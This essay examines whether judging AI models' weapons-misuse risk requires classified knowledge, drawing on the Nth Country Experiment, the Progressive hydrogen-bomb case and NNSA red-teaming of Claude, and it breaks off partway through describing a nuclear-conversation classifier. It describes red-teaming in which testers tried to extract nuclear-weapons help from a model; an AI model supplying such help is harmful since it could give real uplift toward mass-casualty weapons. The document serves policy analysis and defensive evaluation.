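# Does assessing catastrophic AI misuse require classified knowledge?

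## The claim and the kinds of knowledge it rests on

A misuse assessment is a judgement of how much an AI model would help someone cause deliberate harm on a large scale. Governments and AI developers assess the large language models behind chatbots and coding tools, often before release, and look mostly at nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and major cyberattacks. One view is that only security agencies can do this work. These are intelligence, signals or weapons bodies that work with secrets, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, or the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons. The opposing view is that most of the relevant knowledge is public, and that people with clearances can pass on the rest to a civilian assessor, meaning a regulator, standards body, institute, company or academic group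 that is not a security agency.

Written out as an argument, the case for the security agencies has four premises:

1. Judging misuse takes facts that are not public.
2. Security agencies hold those facts.
3. Civilian assessors cannot hold them, and nobody can pass them on in a usable form.
4. The people who hold the facts can also do the rest of the job, including the testing of the model.

The argument needs all four. Even if bomb designs are secret and nobody can judge a model's nuclear knowledge without them, it doesn't follow that a weapons laboratory should run the whole assessment. A cleared physicist might grade answers that a civilian team collected, or the laboratory might employ nobody who knows how to get a language model to perform well.

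The claim also has stronger and weaker versions, and evidence that refutes one may not affect another. The strongest version is that assessment is impossible without secret information. One sound assessment from open sources would refute this in principle, but a defender can always reply that the assessment missed something they aren't free to disclose, and outsiders can't check. The most useful cases are therefore those in which people assessed the same thing with and without secret information, or in which the secret information later became public.

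A milder claim is that classified knowledge makes an assessment better. Hardly anyone would deny that more information can help, so the dispute is over how much it helps and what drawbacks secrecy brings. A secret assessment has fewer reviewers, and the company whose model failed may never learn why. The most modest claim is that an assessor needs classified knowledge only for some weapons or some steps, perhaps for the design of a warhead but not for breaking into a poorly maintained web server. This claim supports dividing the work between agencies and civilians, but not giving all of it to the agencies.

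### Uplift and the baseline

The quantity that an assessor wants to know is uplift, the rise in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they have the model:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success with the baseline tools})$$

The baseline is whatever the person could do anyway with internet search, textbooks or an older model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, calls the same idea marginal risk in its draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), and asks developers to measure it against the tools attackers already have.

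An invented example shows why the subtraction matters. A plan has two steps, designing something and then making it. Of 100 people with a search engine, 60 would get the design right, and 5% of those would manage to make the thing, so the baseline chance of success is 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%. If everyone had a model that raised the success rate for design to 90% but didn't help with the making, the chance would be 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5%, an uplift of 1.5 percentage points. A tester who looked only at the design step would have seen a 30-point jump and raised the alarm. A different model might leave the design rate at 60% and raise the making rate from 5% to 20%. The chance would then be 12%, an uplift of 9 points, but a written exam on design would not have detected it.

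The answer can therefore depend more on knowing which step is hard than on knowing the easy steps in detail. Whether it is secret which step is hard is a separate question from whether the design is secret.

The formula is a simplification in at least two ways. First, a model's uplift depends on what the attacker already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures each attacker on a ladder where money, staff, materials and training are rungs, some of them already in place. A model adds rungs, and the same rung may be useless to a novice but decisive for a well-equipped laboratory. Second, an assessor would also want to know whether a model could make an attack faster, larger or easier to hide, even if it didn't change the chance of success.

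### What an assessor has to know

In its draft guidance, the AI Safety Institute tells developers to describe, for each danger, the attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, and how much the model helps with each task. This takes five kinds of knowledge: which steps lead to the weapon, which step stops most people, what information is already public, who would try, and how to test a model.

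How public the steps are depends on the weapon. In FedScoop's interview *DHS official*, Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction in 2024, said biological and chemical information was "pretty available in the common parlance and the common internet", while nuclear and radiological research was often on closed networks and maybe on classified systems. This is one official's hedged impression of the written information a model could have taken in during training, and it does not show that the weapons are easy to make. She also described high-end biological and chemical databases that are privately owned and open to paying subscribers, not classified. For cyberattacks, security researchers publish the general methods, but a software flaw that only one agency or criminal gang has found stays secret for as long as they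 can keep it so.

Callahan's remark applies to models as well as assessors. If the biology is on the open internet, a civilian assessor can read it, but it is probably also in the model's training data. Closed networks keep outsiders from checking a model's nuclear answers, but they also keep the material out of its training data. A model may therefore have the least to reveal about nuclear weapons, where assessors most need classified knowledge, unless it can derive the secrets from public physics.

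The step that stops most people is harder to categorize. Some of it is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as a technician's sense that a cell culture is about to fail. Such skill isn't formally classified. Many university and industry scientists have the biological kind without a security clearance, whereas people with hands-on experience of nuclear weapons work mostly in weapons laboratories. Some of the difficulty is physical. Callahan said in GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that physically creating these weapons remained hard. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), an account of her department's report, also listed laboratory access as a hurdle. It raised the concern that cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers,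 might let someone develop weapon components unnoticed.

The AI Safety Institute's draft seems to contradict Callahan here, warning that information about chemical and biological weapons risks "may be closely guarded". Both are probably right. The warning comes under a heading about scarce expertise, and a recipe can be on the internet even if the few people who know where it goes wrong don't share that knowledge.

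For most purposes, an assessor can find out what is already public by searching, as anyone else would. But some of what a search turns up is wrong, so someone has to know which parts of a public document are correct before saying that it would help a bomb-maker. With nuclear weapons, the information needed to check this may be secret even though the document is public.

Threat intelligence is information on who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Much of it is secret because publishing it would expose the informant or the wiretap. Court records and past attacks are public, however, and some of the knowledge is private to AI companies, which can see in their own logs what users ask for. The number of attackers matters as much as their skill. In the invented example, an uplift of 9 percentage points would add roughly one success a year if there were ten attempts, and none if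 there were no attempts.

Testing a model requires its own expertise, mainly in elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. The AI Safety Institute's draft lists the usual means: better prompts, software that lets the model use tools, and further training. Under the draft, testers should also allow for any gap between their own effort and what a real attacker could put in. Hardly any of this knowledge is classified, so a weapons agency starts with no advantage. Academics publish a good deal of it, and the rest belongs to the companies, which know how they trained the model and hold the versions without safeguards.

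Testing does depend on secret knowledge in one respect. So that they don't have to build a real weapon, testers often use a proxy, a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. According to the draft, a proxy should be at least as easy as the real task, so that failure at the proxy suggests failure at the real task. Only someone who knows how hard the real task is can confirm that the proxy meets this standard. That person may need to tell the testers very little, perhaps only yes or no, which is much easier to share than a blueprint.

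### Classification, clearance and need to know

Classified information is information that a government legally restricts to people with a clearance and a need to know it. The United States sorts most of it into three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage disclosure could do. Nuclear weapons information has its own legal category, Restricted Data, and is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with material up to a certain level. Need to know is a separate decision that the person's job requires particular material, so a Top Secret clearance doesn't by itself let a biologist read classified information about warheads.

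Neither test requires the biologist to work for a spy agency. A regulator's employee can pass both, so the premise that civilian assessors cannot hold secrets needs evidence about actual regulators, their buildings and their staff. Governments and companies also keep some information that is controlled but unclassified. They limit who receives it, but recipients don't need a clearance. A set of test questions about dangerous pathogens could well be in this category. The fact that information isn't public therefore doesn't show that only a security agency can have it.

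Security agencies are also not always military. The NSA belongs to the defence department, but the NNSA is part of the Department of Energy, a civilian department that also funds a great deal of ordinary physics. In *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, Jill Hruby, who headed the NNSA in 2024 as an under secretary of energy, called the department unique among federal agencies in how it merges science and national security. Civilians with clearances therefore already look after the most closely held weapons knowledge in the country. It is still an open question whether bodies outside the weapons establishment can be given access to it, and how much.

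### How the claim entered AI policy

In October 2023 the White House issued Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's main order on AI. It directed the Secretary of Energy to build tools to test whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, among others. The Secretary was to consult private AI laboratories, academics and outside evaluators. The order also told NIST to start work on guidance and benchmarks for harmful capabilities, focusing on cybersecurity and biosecurity. Homeland Security had 180 days to report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. These tasks did not yet separate secret testing from open testing.

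The Department of Homeland Security delivered its report to the White House in April 2024 and released it that June, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024). Although the order had covered all four kinds of threat, Callahan's office concentrated on chemical and biological ones and left nuclear and radiological threats to a separate, classified report by the Department of Energy. Callahan gave GZERO Media several reasons: AI-driven innovation in chemistry and biology was further along, some models already contained chemical and biological formulas, and nuclear matters were the Energy Department's speciality. The division was therefore only partly about secrecy, and also depended on which danger looked nearer and which office had the experts.

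The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) based a testing scheme on this split. Companies could choose whether to take part in any of the testing.

| Risk | Unclassified testing | Classified testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI Safety Institute | NSA, through its AI Security Center |
| Chemical and biological weapons | AI Safety Institute | Still to be planned by the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute |
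| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department, mainly the NNSA | Energy Department, mainly the NNSA, using Restricted Data and classified threat information |

The drafters planned classified testing differently for each kind of risk. For cyberattacks, they described the classified tests as complementary to the open ones and gave the NSA 120 days to develop the ability to run them. For chemical and biological weapons, they asked only for a roadmap within 210 days and a pilot project within 270. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on an offensive weapon, a risk of secret testing that its advocates don't often mention. The drafters took the lead away from the civilian institute only on nuclear risk, and even there the NNSA was to run unclassified tests alongside the classified ones. Agencies had to share their results with the institute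 within 30 days, as far as the protection of secrets allowed, and the institute was to be the main channel for telling a company that its model was dangerous.

The memorandum fell well short of claiming that assessment is impossible without secrets. It fits the view that secrets help in general and are indispensable in the nuclear case. It also noted that AI systems had already drawn new insight from redacted and anonymised data, and said the defence, energy and intelligence agencies should therefore consider what this meant for declassification and for protecting their secrets. A patient reader with a good model can sometimes work out a fact that is still classified.

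Neither document is still in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the 2023 order as rescinded and describes a newer one, Executive Order 14409, as concerned mainly with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* replaced the 2024 memorandum. It deals largely with the government's own use of AI and assigns the drafting of standard national security tests to the Director of National Intelligence and to the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the NSA. The new memorandum gives no task to the Commerce Department, which houses NIST and its institute.

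Civilian agencies are still involved. The NIST centre for AI testing is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes guidance that the centre wrote in 2026 with the NSA's AI centre and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. But the NSA's role has grown. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the agency was taking a key role in the government's new voluntary programme for testing models, though its deputy director would not say which companies had joined.

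## Working out bomb design from open sources: the Nth Country Experiment and the Progressive case

Nuclear weapons are the strongest case for leaving misuse assessment to the security agencies, because governments have kept bomb design secret from the start. But most of the secrets are facts about nature, so a capable outsider can try to work them out from public sources (rederivation). In the 1960s a US weapons laboratory had newcomers try this with an atomic bomb, and in 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine from printing a writer's account of the hydrogen bomb. Records of both episodes also show what people with secret knowledge could add.

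### The Nth Country Experiment

When France tested a bomb in 1960, it became the fourth nuclear power, and American analysts began to worry about an unknown "Nth" country that might come next. President Kennedy warned in 1963 of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, decided to run an experiment to find out how hard it would be for an Nth country to design a bomb without access to classified information.

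Work on the experiment began in May 1964. Frank (1967) explained in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* that a country that wants a small nuclear arsenal has two big technical problems, making the nuclear material and designing the weapon. The experiment dealt only with design. The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics, and in March 1965 added Robert Selden, an Army officer who had also just finished one. None of them had worked on weapons. Dobson had studied radioactive decay, Pipkorn solid materials and Selden liquid helium. Selden recalled that all he had known about explosives was that TNT was one.

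The rules were strict, and they matter for what one can conclude:

- The designers could use any unclassified source they could find, but had to record every one.
- They could ask the laboratory for calculations or experiments, but only in writing and only through a committee. The staff who did this work could use only methods from the open literature.
- They were to assume that any material could take any shape. This removed the problems of buying materials and making parts.
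- The explosion had to be big enough for a small nation to gain influence abroad by owning a few such bombs.

The committee feared that the designers would learn from other people's facial expressions. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) mentions "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" as well-known security leaks. The committee also volunteered no information. Frank compared it to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the other way.

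The laboratory had planned on one year. The designers completed a first design in December 1965. Some calculations that they expected to take a month or two then led them to a new level of understanding, and they submitted the final design in December 1966. The work took about three person-years. A less ambitious team might have needed less time. The designers chose the harder of the two approaches that the United States had used in 1945, partly because they found it more interesting, and said they could have finished the easier one much sooner. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, two Livermore weapons physicists who reviewed the work, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than about an appealing scientific problem.

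Eby and Germain checked the design with computer codes that the designers had never had, and got results that disagreed with some of the designers' figures. They also thought the designers had no good reason to be confident in the predicted size of the explosion, but the designers believed the bomb was credible without a test. In April 1967 the laboratory held a hypothetical test, where staff told the designers to assume that the device had been fired and gave them results, and the committee served a cake with "Welcome to the Club" on it.

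Even then, Dobson and Selden apparently didn't get a clear answer. They spent the following months briefing the CIA, the State Department and others, and the laboratory asked audiences not to reveal anything classified in their questions, to keep the two men in their "unclassified" state. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes government records, they learned whether the design would work only after their last briefing at Livermore. Dobson remembered Frank telling them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

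The experiment supports both sides of the dispute. Three people without secret knowledge produced a bomb design that weapons designers thought would work, which is evidence against relying on classification to prevent this. But the three couldn't tell how good their design was. They were right that the bomb would explode, but insiders still found fault with their numbers. A country could have found out by building and testing the bomb, but an assessor checking a model's answer can't do that and has to ask someone who already knows.

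The experiment is also a single trial with no comparison group. Frank called the three typical of the physicists Livermore hired, but Livermore was selective. When a briefing audience asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not, and put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They had some help that an isolated group would lack, including a laboratory's computers, but they couldn't talk their ideas through with experienced colleagues.

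### What the laboratory still keeps secret

The designers' notes on security are among the most useful surviving pages. Because they worked inside the laboratory fence, they sometimes overheard a remark or saw something odd. Once, a secretary hurried around collecting notices for a talk that had been sent out before the talk was declassified, and the designers inferred that its subject mattered to the laboratory. They observed that the remarks they overheard were informative because the speakers knew the answer, and that none would have counted as a leak if somebody ignorant of weapons had made it.

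When a cleared physicist marks an AI model's answer "correct", anyone who sees the mark learns that the answer is right, which they couldn't tell from the answer alone. Civilian testers would like weapons laboratories to provide such judgments, but even a yes or no can be harmful. The Livermore committee dealt with this problem by putting every exchange in writing and giving the designers no verdict while they were still working.

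Almost sixty years later, the Energy Department still withholds the report's main conclusions, most of the design and the list of publications that the designers used. Every publication on the list was public, but the department protects the list because it would show which parts of a very large literature had helped. In the 1969 report, somebody also asks the designers what information they would now tell their spies to steal. The department has withheld their answer, which would show roughly what secret knowledge adds for someone who has already read the public literature.

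The National Security Archive has appealed against some of these cuts because it suspects that the reviewers removed material the government had already released. But it finds it hard to fault the judgement that weapon designs deserve special protection. The full design report also exists, but an official told a requester that it would first need a declassification review, which would take "quite a long time", according to correspondence posted on MuckRock, a site for public records requests.

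John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, made a similar attempt in 1976 with far fewer resources. According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, he designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information to show that plutonium needed better safeguards. Phillips described himself as a below-average physics student and argued that if he could do it, almost any intelligent person could. The government classified his paper. His argument depends on the design being sound, and the people best able to confirm that weren't free to discuss it.

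George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, challenged his graduate students for years to produce a workable hydrogen bomb design, and none of them managed it. A hydrogen bomb is much harder to design than a fission bomb, and the students had other work, but their failure is still a reason not to generalise from the people who succeeded.

### Restricted Data and information "born secret"

The government could classify a student's paper because nuclear weapons information is Restricted Data no matter who produces it. Congress created this category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Since 1954, it has covered all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and on the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

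Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, and officials can only declassify it, as Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Other information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it.

The Nth Country designers received Q clearances, which give access to nuclear weapons secrets, even though the experiment depended on their seeing none. They needed the clearances to be allowed to hold their own notebooks. Their briefings drew entirely on open sources, and somebody joked that they should be marked "Unclassified-Restricted Data", but under the law they were Secret Restricted Data. The only unclassified facts were that the experiment had taken place without secrets and that it had worked.

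### United States v. Progressive

In 1978 the editors of *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland (2005) later described himself as a nuclear weapons abolitionist, and he and the editors hoped that showing how the bomb worked would start a public debate about it. He had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he read what he could find, visited weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission and interviewed employees, usually telling them who he was and what he wanted. He had no clearance and saw no classified weapons documents, though someone may have revealed a secret in conversation. His method therefore excluded classified information less strictly than the Livermore experiment, whose committee had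 tried to rule out such leaks.

In February 1979 the magazine asked the Energy Department to check the finished article for technical accuracy. The department replied that a significant part of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite that part. The editors refused, and the government sued. Judge Robert Warren temporarily stopped publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction later that month. To his knowledge, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

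Goodale (1979) pointed out in *‘Born Classified’*, a column published while the magazine waited for the ruling, that under the government's theory it didn't have to show that anyone had classified the information or that Morland had taken it from a government source. It only had to show that the article fitted the legal definition and that the publisher had the required state of mind.

#### The physicists disagree

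Both sides submitted sworn statements from physicists. For the government, Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate, stated that the article's design concepts did not appear in the public literature and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programmes knew them. For the magazine, Theodore Postol of Argonne National Laboratory stated that any competent physicist could derive the contents from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. The magazine had nobody with direct knowledge of weapon design until Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at Livermore, unexpectedly came forward to dispute the government's claims.

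The question was whether certain facts were public. Only someone who knew the secret could judge whether a given public sentence gave it away, so the uncleared side was at a disadvantage until Kidder, a cleared expert, joined it. Even then, the cleared experts on the two sides disagreed about how useful the facts would be to somebody else.

In the statements excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, one expert found nothing in the article that a reader wouldn't reach from well-known physical principles. Another replied that analysing the public material did not "compel the derivation" of all the essentials. Both can be true, because someone who already knows the answer can work back to it from a textbook, while someone who doesn't may see several possible approaches and no reason to prefer one.

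In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) agreed with the government that public sources suggested several possible designs for a hydrogen bomb, but that none correctly described the type the United States used. He accepted that the *Progressive* article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he worried that it might help a medium-sized country with those resources save time by avoiding "blind alleys".

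A blind alley held back German reactor research during the Second World War. Quist describes how physicists in the United States chose in 1940 to withhold a measurement indicating that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and gave up on graphite for the rest of the war. They used heavy water instead, but never had enough of it for the key experiments. They could have found the right value themselves, but they had no published figure to check theirs against.

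#### How public facts become secret together

The government conceded that parts of Morland's article were already public, but argued that the danger lay in setting out concepts that nobody had disclosed "in conjunction with one another". This is secrecy by compilation, in which a collection of information is secret even though each piece may be harmless and public.

The idea sounds like a lawyer's trick, but a little arithmetic makes it more plausible. Suppose the public literature offers three believable answers to each of five design questions. There are

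$$3^5 = 243$$

possible combinations, and a patient reader can find the ingredients of every one in a library. An article that names the right combination contains no individual fact that wasn't on the shelves, but it rules out the other 242. How much work it saves depends on how the reader could have found the mistakes. If each question can be checked separately, there are only ten wrong answers to eliminate. If an error shows up only when the whole design fails, there may be 242 failures.

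In effect, Postol argued that a competent reader can use physics to check the questions one by one, and Bethe argued that outsiders hadn't managed to do so in practice. The Nth Country result supports Postol for a simple atomic bomb. It somewhat supports Bethe for the hydrogen bomb, because Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden wrote that they saw no way to design a credible one without testing. They added that they had once felt much the same about the simpler bomb.

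#### Why the government gave up

The government's case collapsed over the summer. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the other US weapons laboratory. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren ruled that declassifying it by mistake didn't make it public. Meanwhile, a group of Argonne scientists complained in a letter that the government had confirmed in its own court papers that Morland's design was substantially correct, which no reader could have deduced from unclassified sources. A student newspaper in Berkeley printed the letter.

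Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to a senator describing how much he had learned from public sources. Hansen had earlier run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb, which would be won by the first entrant whose design the Energy Department classified. The contest was a joke, but it made a serious point. If the department classified only good designs, its decisions would reveal which designs were good. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published Hansen's letter on 16 September 1979, and the government asked to drop the case because there was little left to protect. The appeal ended on 1 October with a bare dismissal by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979).

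Morland's article came out in November. A month later he published corrections, drawing partly on what he had learned during the trial over whether to suppress the article.

No higher court ever ruled on whether the government can apply the born-secret doctrine to a private citizen who works from public sources. The Justice Department announced in 1980 that it wouldn't prosecute anyone over the affair. Officials were gentler in 2015, when the physicist Kenneth Ford published a memoir about the hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department objected to parts of it, but History News Network reported that the department didn't try to force changes or block the book.

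### Could a model's answer be Restricted Data?

Language models are good at combining scattered public material, which is what got Morland taken to court. Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers, think the Atomic Energy Act could well apply to these models. A model's correct instructions for a nuclear weapon might count as a communication of Restricted Data even if the model had assembled them entirely from public text. The statute covers information regardless of who or what produces it, so the lack of a human author is no defence.

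They distinguish between models that a company keeps on its own servers and open-weight models. A company can filter the output of a model on its own servers, so perhaps only particular answers would be born secret. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone can run the model without the filter. If users could extract weapons information from those weights, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the information there, and the company couldn't recall them once they were published.

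To convict somebody, the government would also have to prove that the person intended to injure the United States, or at least had reason to believe that someone would use the data to injure it. The government could also seek an injunction, as it did in 1979. Zhang and Henderson note that Warren treated "reason to believe" as more or less satisfied once he had decided that the information was dangerous. They add that a prosecutor could cite AI companies' own public warnings that their models might soon help with nuclear weapons.

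This analysis relies heavily on one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which binds no other court. Free-speech law could also lead to a different result. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a language model to create, though probably not the model's weights. They examine two possible policies, requiring government approval before a model's release and classifying AI research, and see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classification. They write that if the government classified research, it would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat before it could stop a publication. Warren thought the government had met that test for the hydrogen bomb, but a judge might not think a garbled chatbot answer meets it.

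#### Private testers

To test how well a model can answer questions about bomb design, a civilian institute has to write the questions, keep an answer key and grade the results. The law applies differently to each of these steps.

Questions on declassified physics should be safe, because the statute excludes declassified data. Questions that probe the difficult parts of a design are riskier, because a good question can be informative. Dobson and his colleagues reported that much of their problem was coming up with the right questions. A list of those questions from someone who knew why they were the right ones would have saved the designers a good deal of time.

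Keeping an answer key is riskier. Correct answers may be Restricted Data however the institute arrived at them. The criminal provisions that Zhang and Henderson describe depend on intent or knowledge, and an institute that locks its key away and tests models for safety has no intent to injure anyone. Even so, the Livermore rules required the designers to protect whatever they deduced from unclassified sources, and it would be rash to assume that a private body has more freedom than a weapons laboratory had. Sharing the key with a contractor or a foreign partner would be riskier still.

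Grading raises a practical problem before a legal one, because graders who have never had access to weapons information can't be sure that their answer key is right. The institute could send the key to the Energy Department and ask, but *The Progressive* did roughly that with its article, and the government sued to stop publication. Graders with clearances could do the work, but they would be restricted in what they could tell the institute. The magazine's lawyers faced a similar restriction in 1979, when they obtained Q clearances and read the secret evidence but could not discuss it with their clients. Morland and the editors had refused clearances because the required agreements would have stopped them from publishing.

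The Progressive case shows that outsiders can receive secrets, since even the lawyers for a hostile magazine did. But an independent assessor given secrets would lose much of its freedom to explain its findings. A company can avoid this problem by letting the government do the nuclear assessment, as Anthropic did when it let the NNSA test its Claude models.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and guidance so that developers know when a model raises a nuclear secrecy problem. They argue that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies, but smaller ones need a clear procedure. The uncertainty also affects civilian regulators. SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, would have made developers liable for mass-casualty harms, including nuclear ones. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may already reserve control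 of nuclear information to the federal government. If so, a state couldn't regulate that part of the risk, however good its experts were.

#### Repeating the experiment with a model

The obvious modern version of the Nth Country Experiment would replace the three physicists with a language model. Some things would be easier, since a model can't pick up hints from colleagues' expressions and software can log every exchange. But the rule that the designers identify every source would be hard to follow, because nobody can list which documents in a model's training data contributed to a particular answer. Those documents may well include Morland's article, Hansen's writings and later leaks, so a correct answer could be recalled rather than rederived.

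Whether a model recalls a leaked design or derives it may not matter to an assessor, because an attacker can use the help either way. The difference matters a great deal for the argument about secrecy, because deriving the design would show that the secret was never safe, not just that it got out. Telling the two apart would take somebody who knew both the correct design and what had leaked, and most such people work in the weapons laboratories.

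### From a paper design to a weapon

Even if people without secrets can design a bomb, it takes several more steps to conclude that the secrecy is pointless and that assessors can ignore it. Zhang and Henderson go part of the way toward that conclusion, suggesting that if models can reconstruct nuclear secrets for anyone, governments should perhaps rely less on restricting information and more on controls further downstream.

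Knowing how a nuclear weapon works is different from being able to make one. On this point, the National Security Archive cites a 1995 article by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, the classic account of tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons work. They argue that designing a weapon takes judgement shared across a community, where senior colleagues review junior colleagues' proposals, and that building one takes practical skill with electronics and explosives. They conclude that if people stopped designing and building nuclear weapons, the world could to some extent "uninvent" them, even if the documents survived.

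Frank held a similar view. He told his audiences that after the war many people seemed to believe in a secret that could pass to another country on a few pieces of paper. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but he thought most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer. The designers' complaints fit this view. They had nobody to argue with, and in the early months they put off asking for help because they didn't want to look foolish.

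Three newcomers, cut off from the weapons designers who supposedly hold the essential judgement, still produced a design that those designers thought would work. This is good evidence that one can design a crude bomb on paper without years of working among them. It is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge in general, because the three had long training in experimental physics and the rules did not require them to cast or machine anything, the part of the job where hands-on skill matters most.

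The need for tacit knowledge probably slows a determined state with money and time but doesn't stop it, since the state can learn by trial and error as the first nuclear powers did. This argument is much less convincing for a small group, because each error uses up scarce material and may attract attention. Biologists can give novices harmless laboratory work to test directly whether a model makes up for missing hands-on skill, but a similar civilian trial with plutonium is hard to imagine.

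Getting fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion, is a larger obstacle than designing the bomb. An appendix to Frank's report estimated that a reactor and processing plants for plutonium would typically cost $60 million in the money of the time, plus about $10 million a year, and would need several hundred staff. Assembling the weapons would take roughly another 400 people. The appendix listed plutonium production as the project's major expense. In 2025, the National Security Archive still called access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

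Even a perfect bomb design from an AI model would add little to most attackers' chance of building a bomb, because they would lack the fissile material. A civilian assessor can reach this conclusion without classified knowledge, because although the design is classified, it is public knowledge that the material is the hardest part.

This reasoning fails for anyone who already has the material or could get it. Warren's medium-sized nation is one example, and a capable terrorist group is another. In the years after the attacks of September 2001, Selden, who went on to become chief scientist of the US Air Force, worried about such a group. He thought it "certainly possible" for terrorists to build a bomb if they had real technical skill and a lot of resources. Saving months on the design could matter to them, and so could having a design that works rather than one that only looks right. To judge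 how much a model would help them, an assessor would need a weapons designer to check the model's answers, and would also need to know whether any such group exists and what material it could obtain.

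## The US nuclear agency's tests of Claude

In April 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began a partnership in which NNSA staff tested whether the models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic later said that nuclear weapons information is so sensitive that a private company would find it hard to judge the risk alone. Both sides of the dispute can cite this case. People with secret knowledge did the testing, as the security agencies' advocates say they must, but the same people then found a way to give a private company something it could use.

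### Testing in a top secret environment

NNSA testers red-teamed Claude, which means they played the attacker and tried to get harmful help from it. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported in November 2024 that the testers had started with Claude 3 Sonnet and worked in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, in such an environment.

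As at Livermore, a weapons expert's questions can be as sensitive as the answers, so the testing environment matters. Anthropic could have read every question asked on its ordinary servers. On a protected network, the experts could presumably ask what a real designer would ask, follow up on a promising answer and record which answers were right, without showing anyone their assessments.

The tests didn't decide whether the public got the models. By November 2024 the NNSA had permission to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet until the following February, but Anthropic had released the model in June, so at least part of the testing came afterwards. The agency is still worried about speed. According to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, the agency's head, Brandon Williams, told a conference in 2026 that the government could no longer set the pace in AI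 or accept procurement cycles of five to seven years. The NNSA had just authorised its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data, which might help it bring in new models faster.

Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA found, so the public can't tell whether the testers got anything useful out of Claude, whether the newer model did better than the older one, or whether anyone compared either with a baseline such as a search engine. Axios quoted Wendin Smith, an NNSA official, as saying that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". She may well have been right, but the evidence for this is in the unpublished results. Good evidence would be an answer that looked harmless to a civilian physicist but alarmed a weapons designer, or the reverse, and the NNSA can hardly publish that.

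Anthropic also told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. In August 2025 it announced a tool for spotting dangerous conversations.

### How the NNSA's knowledge became a filter

The tool is a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. After a year of red teaming, Anthropic and the NNSA built it together with the Energy Department's national laboratories, in four steps:

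1. The NNSA drew on its red teaming to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that separate a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's team receive it.
2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that could label conversations as they happened.
3. Starting from example prompts that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some benign, and ran them through the classifier.
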